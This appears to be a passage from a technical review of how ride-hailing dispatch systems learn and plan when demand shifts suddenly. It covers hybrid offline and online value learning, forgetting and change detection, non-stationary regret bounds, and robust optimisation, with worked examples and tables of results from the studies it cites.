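In Cities I and III, the offline values achieved roughly 70 per cent of the online gain, so most of the benefit came from looking ahead rather than from updating the values online. In City II, which had the most cancellations, the offline and online gains were about equal. Sadeghi Eshkevari and colleagues think that the online values had too little data early in the day, which led to many matches that riders then cancelled. All of these results come from ordinary days, when old data are most useful.

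Training a policy from scratch while it runs can also be expensive. *Robo-taxi Fleet Coordination at Scale via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) compares two policies for a simulated fleet, one trained first on stored data and one started from scratch. The policy started from scratch needed more than 12,000 steps of live learning to match the other, which cost the fleet about \$98,000 in lost revenue and more than \$1 million in unnecessary rebalancing. The policy trained on stored data kept improving once live learning began, and never did worse than the policy that had produced the data. A platform gets this advantage only if its stored data still resemble the market.

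V1D3 is a hybrid of this kind. It learns continuously, but five times a day, at hours when demand usually shifts, it blends the live values with a set trained offline on about a month of trips:

$$V(s)\leftarrow \omega V(s)+(1-\omega)V_{\text{offline}}(s).$$

In the version that Tang and colleagues tested, $\omega$ was 0.2, so each blend gave the offline values 80 per cent of the weight. They compared it with an offline method and with a competition-winning method that learned only online. In City C, where drivers were scarcest, these were the changes from matching by distance alone:

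| | Online only | Offline only | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver income, weekdays | +3.9% | +0.9% | +5.5% |
| Driver income, weekends | +5.3% | +2.2% | +8.0% |
| Completion rate, weekdays | −3.8% | +2.8% | +3.0% |
| Completion rate, weekends | −2.9% | +4.3% | +0.5% |

Drivers earned the most under the hybrid, which also avoided the online method's drop in completed trips. Tang and colleagues suggest that training on more data gives a smoother set of values, which spreads drivers more evenly. But each row covers only two days, and the online method's completion rate varied widely. That method also came from another team, so it may have differed from the hybrid in other ways besides not using offline data.

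The same blend could do harm after a lasting shock. Suppose the live value of a position downtown has correctly fallen to \$60, while the offline value is still \$150. The next blend sets the value at 0.2 × 60 + 0.8 × 150 = \$132, which undoes four-fifths of the correction. In a busy zone, the value could fall back to \$60 within the hour, but the next blend would raise it again. In a quiet zone with two trips a day, the value would never get far from the old one. The platform would have to recognise that the market had changed, then lower the weight on the offline set or rebuild it from recent data.

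Li, Parker and Hao tested a second hybrid in *A Value-based Dynamic Learning Approach for Vehicle Dispatch in Ride-Sharing*, simulating shared rides in Manhattan on two days in May 2016. They trained values on nine similar days, then updated them live every ten minutes using a blend that gave the offline model 90 per cent of the weight. In the evening peak, live updating raised the share of requests served by 0.48 percentage points on one day and 0.26 on the other. Between midnight and 8 am, when the number of requests changed more, it added 1.57 and 1.21 points. This fits the idea that live learning helps more when conditions are changing, though a normal night is very different from a pandemic.

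### Newer systems still learn mostly before launch

Martin points out that if continuous learning changes the matching algorithm while the pricing team is running a test, the team can't easily tell which change caused the result. An early version of Lyft's algorithm made a noticeable number of poor matches because it overlooked some details of the marketplace.

Two systems that DiDi described in 2026 finish learning before they go live. In *ALIGN-HOLD*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) present a policy that decides whether to make a possible match now or hold it in case a better one appears. They first train a scoring model on pairs of similar past decisions in which one led to a completed trip and the other didn't, such as an order that failed with one driver and succeeded with the next. They then freeze the scoring model and use it to train the policy in a simulator.

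In a 28-day randomised trial in Brazil, with about 100,000 requests a day, this policy completed more trips, raised driver income and reduced rider cancellations compared with EXHOLD, the system it replaced. DiDi has since adopted the policy across its Brazilian market. Its inputs include current supply and demand, so its decisions can change with conditions even when its learned rules stay the same. After a shock, though, those rules would still reflect how riders and drivers responded to waits and offers before the shock.

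The other system, *GenMatch*, learned to produce whole sets of matches from records of completed rides. In live tests it raised the completion rate by 3.9 per cent and the share of requests that drivers accepted by 2.3 per cent, and shortened pickups by 1.8 per cent. These gains are larger than those in DiDi's earlier trial of online values, but the two trials used different baselines, so the comparison doesn't show that offline learning is better.

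Uber uses its learned values in more than 400 cities, and has extended them to match and rebalance driverless cars. It still retrains weekly, but it continually checks the values against what drivers earn. When accuracy falls, the matching system automatically relies on the values less often. This limits the damage from outdated estimates but does not correct them. Uber says it is exploring real-time temporal-difference updates. It names delayed feedback as a key difficulty, because the full effect of a match may not appear until hours later.

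## Detecting a change and forgetting old data

Uber's matcher relies less on outdated values when they lose accuracy, but this does not remove the old data. To replace the values, a platform has to decide how much old data to discard and when. The estimates will still reflect the old market if it discards too little, and will rest on a few noisy days if it discards too much.

### Windows, discounting and restarts

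A *sliding window* uses only the latest observations, such as those from the last 28 days, and weights them equally. *Discounting* keeps every observation but reduces its weight as it ages, as a constant learning rate like Lyft's also does. A *restart* drops all earlier data at a chosen moment and begins again.

Suppose demand in a zone falls overnight from 100 requests a day to 20 and stays there. A week later, a 28-day average still includes 21 days from before the fall, so it is 80 requests a day, which is 60 too high, or 75 per cent of the original error. A 10-day average includes three days from before the fall, so it is 44, which is 24 too high, or 30 per cent of the original error.

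The shorter window is noisier because averaging $n$ independent days divides the daily variation by $\sqrt n$, so a 10-day average varies about 1.7 times as much as a 28-day one. In a zone with two requests a day, chance variation is 22 per cent of the 10-day average and 13 per cent of the 28-day one. A 10-day window also counts three days of the week twice, which can skew the average if demand varies by day of the week. Instacart accepted drawbacks like these when it cut its training data to ten days at most.

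The next table compares the three approaches after the same drop. The two discount rates give the same long-run noise as the two windows, and the restart comes three days after the drop.

| | Error left after 7 days | After 14 days | After 28 days | Noise, as a share of daily variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28-day window | 75% | 50% | 0% | 19% |
| 10-day window | 30% | 0% | 0% | 32% |
| Discounting by 6.9% a day | 61% | 37% | 14% | 19% |
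| Discounting by 18.2% a day | 25% | 6% | under 1% | 32% |
| Restart | 0% | 0% | 0% | 50% on day 7, 20% on day 28 |

Discounting adapts faster at first than the matching window because it gives the newest days more weight, but it never drops the old ones completely. The restart removes the whole error at once, but its estimate on day 7 uses only four days of data.

A restart also deletes learned information that is still correct after the shock, such as the time a trip takes at night. Nonaka, Ambrozak and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Restarts in Non-Stationary Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, criticise an existing algorithm for discarding everything it has learned and for restarting on a schedule, whether or not its policy still suits the conditions. Their partial, adaptive and selective restarts reduced the reward lost, relative to the best possible policy, by up to 91 per cent in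 simple test environments.

### French electricity in lockdown

In *Adaptive Methods for Short-Term Electricity Load Forecasting During COVID-19 Lockdown in France*, Obst, de Vilmarest and Goude (2020) directly measured how much forgetting old data helps in a real shock. They trained a model of French national electricity consumption on data from 2012 to August 2019 and ran it through the lockdown that began in mid-March 2020. The model adds up separate effects for the day of the week, the time of year, the temperature, and consumption one day and one week earlier.

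The adaptive versions multiply each effect by a factor and revise the factors as new data arrive. One version uses discounting. Another uses a *Kalman filter*, which tracks how uncertain each factor is and revises it more when the uncertainty is large. In a third version, the researchers sharply raised that uncertainty at the start of lockdown, which works like a partial restart. These are the average percentage errors:

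| | 1 Sept 2019–15 March 2020 | 16 March–15 April | 16 April–7 June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed model | 1.39% | 4.83% | 3.12% |
| Discounting | 1.26% | 3.94% | 1.97% |
| Kalman filter | 1.26% | 3.66% | 1.89% |
| Kalman filter with a break at lockdown | – | 2.73% | 1.62% |

In the first month, discounting removed about a quarter of the fixed model's extra error, and the filter with a break removed about 60 per cent. Discounting was slow partly because the researchers had chosen its rate to suit the last year of the training data, which was calm. A platform that tunes its window or learning rate in ordinary months would have the same problem. The break let the model learn very quickly for a short time without making it too sensitive for the rest of the year.

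None of these versions could adapt before the first lockdown data arrived, so for those days Obst and colleagues applied the change already seen in Italy, which had locked down a week earlier. On the first two days, this reduced the typical error to 1,984 megawatts, compared with 3,005 for the fixed model and 2,674 for the filter with a break. But Italian consumption then recovered faster than French consumption. From mid-April, the Italian correction had an error of 6.09 per cent, almost twice the fixed model's.

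A weighted mix of all the models had the lowest error in the first month, 2.54 per cent. The mix included a crude model that treated every day as a Saturday. That model was poor by itself, but its forecasts were too low while the others' were too high, so the errors partly cancelled.

A ride-hailing platform has a harder task because it has hundreds of small data series that its own decisions influence, whereas national electricity consumption is one large, well-recorded series. The French researchers also set the date of the break by hand, since everyone knew when lockdown began. A platform gets no announcement of the week in which commuters stop using a particular station.

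### Raising an alarm

A change detector finds such dates from the data. It calculates a statistic from the record so far and raises an alarm when the statistic passes a threshold. One common choice, the *generalised likelihood ratio* test, tries every point at which the record could be split in two and measures how much better two separate averages fit than one. For a split with $a$ days before it, $b$ days after it and a gap of $d$ between the two averages, the score is

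$$G=\frac{ab}{a+b}\cdot\frac{d^2}{2\sigma^2},$$

where $\sigma$ is the normal daily variation. The statistic is the highest score over all splits.

*DARLING* (Gerogiannis, Huang and Veeravalli, 2026) uses a test of this kind with the threshold $\log(n^{3/2}/\delta)$, where $n$ is the number of observations and $\delta$ sets the tolerated risk of a false alarm. The table applies that threshold to a zone with 28 normal days before a drop, ignoring chance variation in the averages.

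| Size of the drop | Alarm with $\delta=0.05$ | Alarm with $\delta=0.001$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 × daily variation | day 66 | never |
| 2 × daily variation | day 5 | day 8 |
| 4 × daily variation | day 2 | day 2 |

The stricter threshold gives fewer false alarms, and almost all of the added delay is in detecting small changes. The smallest drop never triggers it because 28 days of old data are not enough to establish such a small difference.

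A citywide collapse like that of 2020 is many times larger than daily variation, so almost any detector would have detected it. Choosing when to restart would have been harder. New York's trips fell for about two weeks, so a system that restarted on the second day would have learned from a market that was still falling and would have needed further restarts. Methods designed for sudden changes can also handle gradual ones, and Gerogiannis and colleagues found that theirs did well in simulations of both.

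A single citywide alarm can miss local changes. If the business district loses 500 trips a day and the suburbs gain 500, the total stays the same while the rebalancing targets for both become wrong. Separate alarms for each zone would catch this, but with 200 zones and a 5 per cent false-alarm risk in each, about ten would go off by mistake. The operator would then have to raise the thresholds and accept slower detection.

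Alarms take longest to trigger in quiet zones. A zone with four requests a day normally varies by about two, so losing half its demand looks like ordinary daily variation and may take weeks to detect. A zone with 400 requests a day would trigger an alarm almost immediately after the same percentage loss. Testing neighbouring zones in groups is a possible compromise, since neighbours in New York and Chicago tended to have forecast errors in the same direction.

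A policy also learns more than demand counts. *DARLING*, a reinforcement learning method, tests each combination of state, action and step for a change in the reward or in what happens next. It sets aside some episodes (complete runs of the task) for exploration, in which it acts at random and uses the results only to detect changes.

That can take a great deal of data. Collecting $m$ observations of every combination takes roughly

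$$\frac{mA}{p\,\alpha}$$

episodes, where $A$ is the number of actions, $p$ is the lowest chance of reaching any state by acting at random, and $\alpha$ is the share of episodes set aside. With 30 observations, ten actions, a 1 per cent chance and 5 per cent of episodes, that is 600,000 episodes. If one episode were one driver's day, a fleet of 10,000 would need 60 days, with 500 drivers a day following random instructions. If random driving never reached a district, no amount of time would be enough.

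*DARLING* earned more than every method it was compared with in ten small test problems, which averaged up to 659 changes over 50,000 episodes. *Detection Augmented Learning In Non-Stationary Bandit Environments* (2026) reports consistent gains from a similar combination of detector, forced exploration and ordinary learner. Its nine settings are *bandit* problems, in which an action affects only the immediate reward, whereas a dispatch decision also affects later rewards.

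### What the theory promises after one huge jump

Researchers judge learning in a non-stationary environment, one that changes over time, by its *dynamic regret*:

$$\text{Regret}(T)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big(\rho_t^*-r_t\big).$$

Here $\rho_t^*$ is the average reward of the best policy for the conditions at time $t$, and $r_t$ is the learner's expected reward. The more the environment changes, the more regret is unavoidable. Change can be measured by the number of switches or by the *variation budget*, which limits the total size of all the changes. If the reward from an action drops from 1 to 0.2, that counts as one switch if it happens overnight and 14 switches if it is spread over 14 daily decreases, but the total variation is 0.8 in both cases.

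Cheung, Simchi-Levi and Zhu (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning for Non-Stationary Markov Decision Processes*, analyse a sliding-window algorithm. They prove that its regret over $T$ rounds grows no faster than $T^{3/4}$ times roughly the fourth root of the variation budget, ignoring logarithms and factors for problem size. The bound on regret per round therefore shrinks as $T^{-1/4}$, so halving it takes 16 times as many rounds. The best window lengthens with the square root of $T$ and shortens as the environment changes more. Because operators rarely know the variation budget in advance, the paper also gives a second algorithm that tries different window lengths in successive blocks of time and learns which to use. It has the same guarantee.

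Cheung and colleagues also show that a plain window can mislead, because averaging data from two different markets can describe a market that never existed. In their example, it is always possible to move between two places in one step, but the action that does so keeps changing. The window fills with failed attempts, and the model built from it implies that crossing takes about as many steps as the window is long. To fix this, they plan with more optimistic assumptions than the data alone justifies, so that the policy keeps trying to cross.

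Wei and Luo (2021), in *Non-stationary Reinforcement Learning without Prior Knowledge*, aimed for a stronger and more general result. Their method, MASTER, takes an algorithm designed for stable conditions and runs copies of it with different lifespans. It restarts everything when the rewards depart too far from what stable conditions would allow. In most settings, their stated limit on regret, leaving out constants and logarithms, is

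$$\min\big\{\sqrt{LT},\ \Delta^{1/3}T^{2/3}+\sqrt T\big\},$$

where $L$ is the number of switches plus one and $\Delta$ is the total variation. The method does not need to know either in advance. With one switch in a million rounds, $\sqrt{LT}$ is about 1,400. The corresponding limit for fixed windows, fixed discounts and scheduled restarts is at best about 12,600.

The omitted constants are very large. *Is Prior-Free Black-Box Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning Feasible?* (Gerogiannis, Huang and Veeravalli, 2024) proves that MASTER's tests cannot raise an alarm in a run of fewer than 1.24 billion rounds. A matcher that decides every two seconds, like DiDi's, would take 79 years to complete that many. With the constants included, the limit on loss is higher than the largest possible loss until about 400 trillion rounds.

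In their simulations of 100,000 rounds, MASTER never declared a change. A method with a likelihood-ratio detector declared an average of 8.3 changes when there were ten of moderate size, but only 1.2 when all ten were tiny. In *DARLING*, the same researchers report that the proof of MASTER's limit miscalculates the probabilities of the random schedule, and say they know of no way to repair the error.

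They also prove that, in the worst case, any algorithm's regret is at least a constant multiple of $\sqrt{NT}$, where $N$ is the number of changes. *DARLING* comes close to this minimum if the changes are far enough apart and random actions reach every state often enough.

Even a correct bound of this kind guarantees little in the weeks after a shock like that of 2020. The limit $\sqrt{LT}$ depends on the number of switches, not their size, so it is the same for a lockdown as for a mild change. It also limits only the total loss, not how soon the learner recovers. With hourly rounds and one switch in a year, the limit is about 132, so a platform could earn nothing for five and a half days without exceeding it. The real limit includes constants that make it looser.

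These theories also assume that the environment changes independently of the policy, which isn't true of a market where bad matches drive people away.

### Swapping policies and updating part of a network

A fleet can avoid relearning if it already has a suitable policy. Garces, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2022), in *Multiagent Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Routing and Pickup Problem*, trained neural networks for different levels of demand and gave each a *region of validity*. They use the Wasserstein distance, applied to the number of requests per minute, to measure how far the last hour's demand is from the demand a network was trained on. When the distance exceeds 0.114, the system switches to the network trained on the closest demand. If one level of demand is simply higher than another, the distance is the difference in their averages, so 0.114 corresponds to about seven requests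 an hour.

They tested this with three simulated taxis on a 400-metre square of San Francisco. The fleet combined the network with live planning, and the comparison was a planner that relied on a simple nearest-request rule instead. These are the waits on a scale from 0, for a planner that knows all future requests, to 1, for the worst method:

| Distance from training demand | 0 | 0.017 | 0.067 | 0.117 | 0.15 | 0.35 |
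|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning with the trained network | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.63 | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.52 |
| Planning with the simple rule | 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.64 | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.46 |

The trained network improved performance slightly inside the region and worsened it outside. Switching to a network trained on closer demand restored the advantage, with a 9 per cent relative improvement. The boundary fitted well in this test, but Garces and colleagues derived it from the number of demand samples and a chosen probability, not from where performance starts to fall, so another network might start to fail inside the boundary or only some way beyond it.

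The method also measures only how many requests arrive. If demand moved from offices to homes while the total stayed the same, the distance would stay near zero and the fleet would keep using the old network. The researchers point out that including pickup and drop-off locations would address this. But the fleet would still need a stored policy for a similar pattern, just as Kumar and Tiwari's forecaster needs a similar past period in its library.

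*MobiWave* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2027) instead updates part of a single network while it runs. The system compares recent conditions with past ones from similar hours, zones and levels of supply and demand. It gives more weight to differences that matter for dispatch, which should keep it from updating every time traffic looks unusual. Updating starts when the drift score passes one threshold and stops only when it falls below a lower one, so small changes in the score do not repeatedly switch updating on and off.

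The system then updates only the network layers that the change seems to affect most. In one simulation, it updated about 62,000 of 136,000 parameters. Before using the new version, it replays a later stretch of recent data with both the old and new versions, starting from the same vehicle positions. It keeps the update only if reward improves by a set margin and service does not worsen beyond a set tolerance. This check makes false alarms less harmful, which may be why a low threshold worked slightly better than a high one.

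The main test used 60 simulated vehicles and measured the share of their time spent without a passenger:

| Simulated change | Frozen policy | Selective updates | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.33% | 29.19% | 3.14 |
| Sudden local shock | 31.30% | 28.66% | 2.64 |
| Gradual shift in commuting | 31.27% | 28.45% | 2.82 |
| Changed roads or travel times | 30.31% | 27.35% | 2.96 |
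| Recurring event | 32.44% | 29.55% | 2.89 |
| Fewer vehicles | 30.85% | 28.02% | 2.83 |

Selective updating did best in every row, but its lead was largest when nothing had changed. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from further training rather than from responding to shocks. The shocks were also mild, since even the frozen policy spent less time empty under a sudden shock than under none. Like the simulations discussed earlier, the replay check holds requests fixed, so it cannot show whether an update would win back lost riders.

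### Networks that lose the ability to learn

All this updating assumes that the network can still learn. Networks that train for a long time on changing data can gradually lose that ability, a problem called *loss of plasticity*. This is different from forgetting, in which new training overwrites old knowledge. In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) trained standard deep networks on long sequences of tasks. The networks eventually learned new tasks no better than shallow networks.

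The methods that preserved plasticity in those tests kept adding variation to the network, for example by resetting a few little-used units to random values. Restarting the whole network would also restore its ability to learn, but would erase everything it had learned. The experiments used image recognition and simulated control problems, so they do not show how many years of updates a dispatch network could take before it began to learn more slowly. Lyft's value function is probably less prone to this problem, because it is a weighted sum of factors and not a deep network. A deep network that had learned continuously through several calm years could be slow to adapt to the next collapse in demand, even if a detector flagged the collapse on the first day.

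## Planning for demand that may be worse than forecast

Detectors and live updates help only once data from the new market start to arrive. Robust optimisation lets the operator prepare before then. The operator decides which kinds of demand are plausible, then chooses the decision with the best worst-case result across them.

### The best worst case

Suppose a platform has 100 vehicles and expects 100 trips in two zones, and each vehicle can serve one trip in its own zone. The forecast puts 80 trips in zone A and 20 in zone B. But A could have anything from 40 to 90 trips, with the rest in B. These are the numbers of trips left unserved:

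| Vehicles placed in A | A has 40 trips | A has 65 | A has 80, as forecast | A has 90 | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 40 | 15 | 0 | 10 | 40 |
| 65 | 25 | 0 | 15 | 25 | 25 |

The robust choice is 65, the midpoint of the range, because moving away from it in either direction makes the outcome worse at one end of the range. It leaves 15 trips unserved whenever the forecast is right. Suppose A has 80 trips on nine days out of ten and 40 on the tenth. The forecast plan then loses an average of 4 trips a day, and the robust plan loses 16. With only these two outcomes, the robust plan loses fewer trips on average only if 40-trip days outnumber 80-trip days.

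An operator who knows something about probabilities can use *distributionally robust optimisation*, which protects against the worst distribution of demand instead of the worst single outcome. Both methods solve

$$\max_{x}\ \min_{P\in\mathcal P}\ \mathbb E_{P}\big[R(x,D)\big],$$

where $x$ is the decision, $D$ is demand and $R$ is the reward. The *ambiguity set* $\mathcal P$ is the collection of demand distributions that the operator wants protection against. If it contains every distribution over the range, the worst one puts all its weight on a single outcome, which gives ordinary robust optimisation. If it contains only one distribution, the operator is trusting the forecast completely.

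A common way to build the set is to fix the mean and variance of demand, according to *Robust identification of drive-by sensing ride-hailing market with Points of Interest monitoring* (2026). Fixing the mean alone changes the plan in the two-zone example. Suppose the set contains every distribution of daily demand in A that lies between 40 and 90 trips and has a mean of 80. In the worst of these, A has 90 trips on 80 per cent of days and 40 on the rest. The best plan now places 90 vehicles in A and loses at most 10 trips a day on average.

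That plan can do badly after a lasting shift. If A's demand falls to 40 and stays there, the mean is no longer 80, and the plan loses 50 trips a day, more than the forecast plan. An ambiguity set centred on old data can therefore increase the losses from a shock. Some versions reduce this risk by treating the mean as uncertain too.

### Robust values for a chain of decisions

For a driver who takes one trip after another, the uncertainty is about what follows each action, such as how soon the next request will come. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, gives the general problem as

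$$\sup_{\pi}\ \inf_{P\in\mathcal P}\ R(\pi,P),$$

where $R(\pi,P)$ is the expected discounted reward of policy $\pi$ when the probabilities of moving between states are $P$. It works like a game in which the planner picks a policy and an imaginary adversary then picks the worst model in the set. The matching value function solves the *robust Bellman equation*:

$$v(s)=\max_{\pi}\ \min_{P\in\mathcal P}\ \sum_{a}\pi(a\mid s)\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,\big[r(s,a,s')+\gamma v(s')\big].$$

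The bracket is the usual payment plus discounted future value. The new part is the minimum, which means the average over next positions uses the least favourable probabilities in the set.

Suppose a driver who arrives downtown is worth \$150 if another request comes quickly and \$60 if not. If the chance of a quick request is 80 per cent, arriving there is worth \$132. If the chance could be as low as 50 per cent, the robust value is \$105, and a residential area with a dependable value of \$115 becomes the better destination. Robust planning therefore assigns lower values to places where future demand is uncertain, as well as to places where it is known to be poor.

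The equation takes a separate minimum in each state. This gives the true worst case if the set is *rectangular*, meaning the adversary's choice in one state does not restrict its choice in any other. A computer can then solve the equation by applying it repeatedly, and each round multiplies the remaining error by at most $\gamma$. Grand-Clément shows that without this independence, even finding the worst case for one fixed policy can be NP-hard, so no known method is fast on every large problem. *Efficient Algorithms for Robust Markov Decision Processes with s-Rectangular Ambiguity Sets* (2026) gives much the same reason for the popularity of rectangular sets.

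The review *Sequential Decision-Making under Uncertainty* (2024) describes two common versions. In one, the adversary sees the planner's action before choosing the probabilities, and in the other it has to commit to them before seeing the action. In the second version, the planner may do better by choosing actions partly at random.

A shock like that of 2020 hits many places through the same causes, so treating their demand as independent describes it poorly. If more people work from home, downtown loses trips and the suburbs may gain some. A rectangular set lets the adversary set downtown demand as if everyone stayed home and suburban demand as if everyone commuted. Both can't happen on the same day, so the resulting policy is more cautious than it needs to be.

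Under the usual assumptions, a policy also gains nothing by learning, although much of the task after a real shock is finding out how the market has changed. In one of Grand-Clément's examples there are two possible models, and the action that works in one fails in the other. The best policy without memory chooses at random and is right half the time. A policy that remembers its first result can identify the model and be right from then on. But if the set of models is rectangular and also includes every blend of them, some policy without memory is always optimal. In the example, the adversary can choose an even blend, under which both actions work equally often and remembering the first result doesn't help.

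### A robust forecast for Manhattan

*Robust Vehicle Rebalancing with Deep Uncertainty in Autonomous Mobility-on-Demand Systems* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2025) connects a neural forecaster to a robust optimiser. Its method, DURO, forecasts a range for the number of requests in each zone in each five-minute period. The network uses past demand in the zone and related zones to produce a Poisson distribution, and the range covers the middle 50, 75 or 95 per cent of outcomes. For a mean of 16 requests, the 75 per cent interval runs from about 11 to 21.

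The optimiser then minimises driving distance plus a large penalty for each unserved request, assuming the worst demand that satisfies

$$L_z\le r_z\le U_z\ \text{ for every zone } z,\qquad \Big|\sum_z (r_z-\mu_z)\Big|\le \Gamma .$$

Here $r_z$ is the number of requests in zone $z$, $\mu_z$ is the forecast, and $L_z$ and $U_z$ are the ends of the interval. The number $\Gamma$ limits how far total demand can differ from its forecast. Each plan covers the next six periods, but the fleet carries out only the first period before the system plans again.

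The two-zone example shows why the second condition matters. If A can have 40 to 90 trips and B can independently have 10 to 60, the worst case is 150 trips for 100 vehicles. Fifty trips then go unserved whether A gets 40 vehicles, 90 or any number in between, so the calculation can't distinguish between these plans. Setting $\Gamma$ to zero fixes the total at 100 trips, and the best plan is again to give A 65 vehicles.

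The data were app trips in Manhattan's 63 taxi zones on weekdays in June 2019. Li and colleagues trained the network on trips up to 24 June and simulated 2,000 vehicles from 7 to 9 am on 27 June. Simulated riders gave up after five minutes.

| Rebalancing method | Average wait (seconds) | Riders who gave up |
|---|---|---|
| Historical average, no uncertainty | 127.3 | 5.1% |
| Neural forecast, no uncertainty | 133.3 | 4.9% |
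| Robust, with ranges set by hand | 123.8 | 4.8% |
| DURO | 123.5 | 4.9% |
| Distributionally robust, in 30 zones only | 133.5 | 5.3% |

DURO cut waits by 3 per cent compared with planning from the historical average and by 7 per cent compared with the neural forecast. Ranges set by hand, from past averages and their usual variation, did just as well, so the gain seems to come from planning for a range of demand, however that range is set. DURO's advantage is that it needs less tuning. The results use each method's best settings on a single morning, so a difference of a fraction of a second is not meaningful.

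The last row is not a fair comparison because the distributionally robust model needed too much memory to rebalance all 63 zones. When both methods rebalanced only 30 zones, the distributionally robust model produced shorter waits and lost fewer riders than DURO. But it took more than five minutes to plan each five-minute period, which was too slow for live use on the computer used. DURO took less than five seconds.

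At first the distributionally robust model could not produce a plan. Its limits on demand came from the same times on 18 earlier days, so if a zone had no requests at 7:00 on any of those days, the plan had to assume there would be none. Li and colleagues fixed this by adding data from five minutes before and after. Even in calm weeks, demand in some zones is likely to fall outside its range over the previous 18 days. If all days are alike, the chance of this is up to 2 in 19 for each zone, or up to six or seven of the 63 zones in each period on average.

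*Conformal prediction* turns this kind of count into a guarantee. *Bridging conformal prediction and scenario optimization* (2025) explains that the method limits the chance of a new outcome falling outside a set built from past cases, whatever the shape of the distribution. The standard guarantee requires old and new cases to be interchangeable, but a demand shock breaks that condition.

The assumed demand distribution can also make an uncertainty set too small before any shock. In Manhattan, DURO's 95 per cent Poisson intervals contained 95 per cent of outcomes on the test day. *Uncertainty Quantification of Spatiotemporal Travel Demand with Probabilistic Graph Neural Networks* reports that similar intervals in Chicago contained only about 83 per cent of ride-hailing outcomes in the first half of March 2020, before the lockdown began, because demand varied more than a Poisson distribution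 allows. An optimiser using those intervals would have failed to plan for about one outcome in six.

### Robust learning for electric fleets

Two studies of electric vehicles build robustness into policy training. *A Robust and Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Electric Vehicle Rebalancing Method* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2022) treats each region of a city as a separate decision-maker. Each region chooses what share of its empty vehicles and of its low-charge vehicles to send to each neighbouring region. The policy has to limit driving while keeping the supply-demand balance and charger use similar across the city.

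Their ambiguity set assumes that the training model is right 95 per cent of the time and that an adversary chooses the next state in the other 5 per cent. The value of the next position then becomes

$$0.95\,v(s')+0.05\,\min_{s}v(s).$$

If the worst position in the city is worth \$20, a destination worth \$150 counts as \$143.50 and one worth \$60 counts as \$58. The adjustment shrinks the differences between destinations by 5 per cent but never changes their ranking. Without the fairness requirement, the best robust policy would be the best ordinary policy with a heavier discount, about 0.94 per step instead of 0.99. Giving less weight to the distant future is sensible when the model may be wrong, but this set does not prepare the fleet for downtown becoming worse than the suburbs.

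They tested the policy in a simulated grid city built from electric taxi records, after changing some of the simulator's settings. Compared with the same method without robustness, it reduced rebalancing distance by 19.6 per cent and improved the fairness score by 75.8 per cent. It also did well against other methods:

| Method | Requests served | Expired orders | Rebalancing distance |
|---|---|---|---|
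| Robust policy | 99.8% | 120 | 206,000 |
| Equal shares to each nearby region | 99.7% | 69 | 215,000 |
| Optimiser with a fairness limit | 93.1% | 1,610 | 188,000 |
| Non-robust learned policy (MADDPG) | 85.1% | 3,460 | 194,000 |
| No rebalancing | 66.9% | 7,640 | – |

The rule in the second row uses no learning or forecast. It keeps a fifth of each region's vehicles in place and sends a fifth to each neighbour. It served almost the same share of requests as the robust policy, and fewer orders expired, but its vehicles drove about 4 per cent further and its fairness score was worse. Much of the protection may therefore come from spreading vehicles out, as with the accessibility constraint in Shenzhen.

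*A Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning Framework for Constrained Urban EV Dispatch* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) uses an ambiguity set with more detail about the city. The set contains every distribution of demand and travel times within a chosen Wasserstein distance of the training data. Garces and colleagues used this distance to decide when to switch networks, but Nguyen and colleagues use it to set how much change the policy trains for. The distance accounts for the map, so a smooth shift between neighbouring areas counts as smaller than scattered changes across the city.

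During training, the system looks for a scenario $\xi$ close to the recorded one, $\hat\xi$, that would hurt the fleet most. The target for each value estimate is

$$r-\lambda\rho+\min_{\xi}\big[\gamma^{\Delta(\xi)}V(s'(\xi))+\lambda\,d(\xi,\hat\xi)\big].$$

Here $\Delta$ is how long the action takes, $d$ is the distance between scenarios and $\rho$ is the size of the set. The factor $\lambda$ penalizes distance. The system raises $\lambda$ if the search keeps finding scenarios further away than a chosen budget, and lowers it if they stay closer.

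Nguyen and colleagues simulated 1,000 vehicles with New York taxi trips, training on 24 days and testing on the following seven. Their full system earned \$1.22 million, compared with \$0.58 million to \$0.70 million for a simple rule and three other learned policies. They also removed its parts one at a time:

| Version | Net profit |
|---|---|
| Full system | \$1.22 million |
| No robustness | \$1.18 million |
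| Robustness with distances that ignore the map | \$1.14 million |
| No optimiser to turn the policy's choices into feasible ones | \$0.66 million |

Robustness therefore added about 3 per cent, and most of the lead over the other methods came from the optimiser. The version with a badly shaped ambiguity set earned less than the version without one. Since the test days directly followed the training days, the result suggests that robustness can raise earnings under ordinary variation, but the test did not cover a collapse in demand.

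### Measured against 2020

New York's app trips fell by 81 per cent between February and April 2020. Li and colleagues' Manhattan data has about 20,000 trips a day, or about 70 requests in an average five minutes, and such a fall would remove about 56 of them. Their best setting allowed the total to differ from its forecast by at most nine. A zone with a forecast of 16 requests would have had about three, below even the 95 per cent interval, which starts at nine. The network also uses recent demand, so its intervals would have adapted downwards as lockdown data came in, but the robust part would have added little in the first days.

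The obvious answer is a wider set. In the two-zone example, this is what it costs:

| Possible trips in A | Robust number of vehicles in A | Most trips lost | Trips lost if the forecast is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 to 90 | 80 | 10 | 0 |
| 40 to 90 | 65 | 25 | 15 |
| 10 to 90 | 50 | 40 | 30 |

The widest set covers an almost complete reversal between the zones. If A had only 10 trips, the forecast plan would lose 70 and the robust plan 40, so the robust plan would save 30. On an ordinary day, it loses 30 more than the forecast plan. If such a reversal lasted 60 days and happened once in ten years, the robust plan would lose about 60 times as many extra trips on ordinary days as it saved during the reversal.

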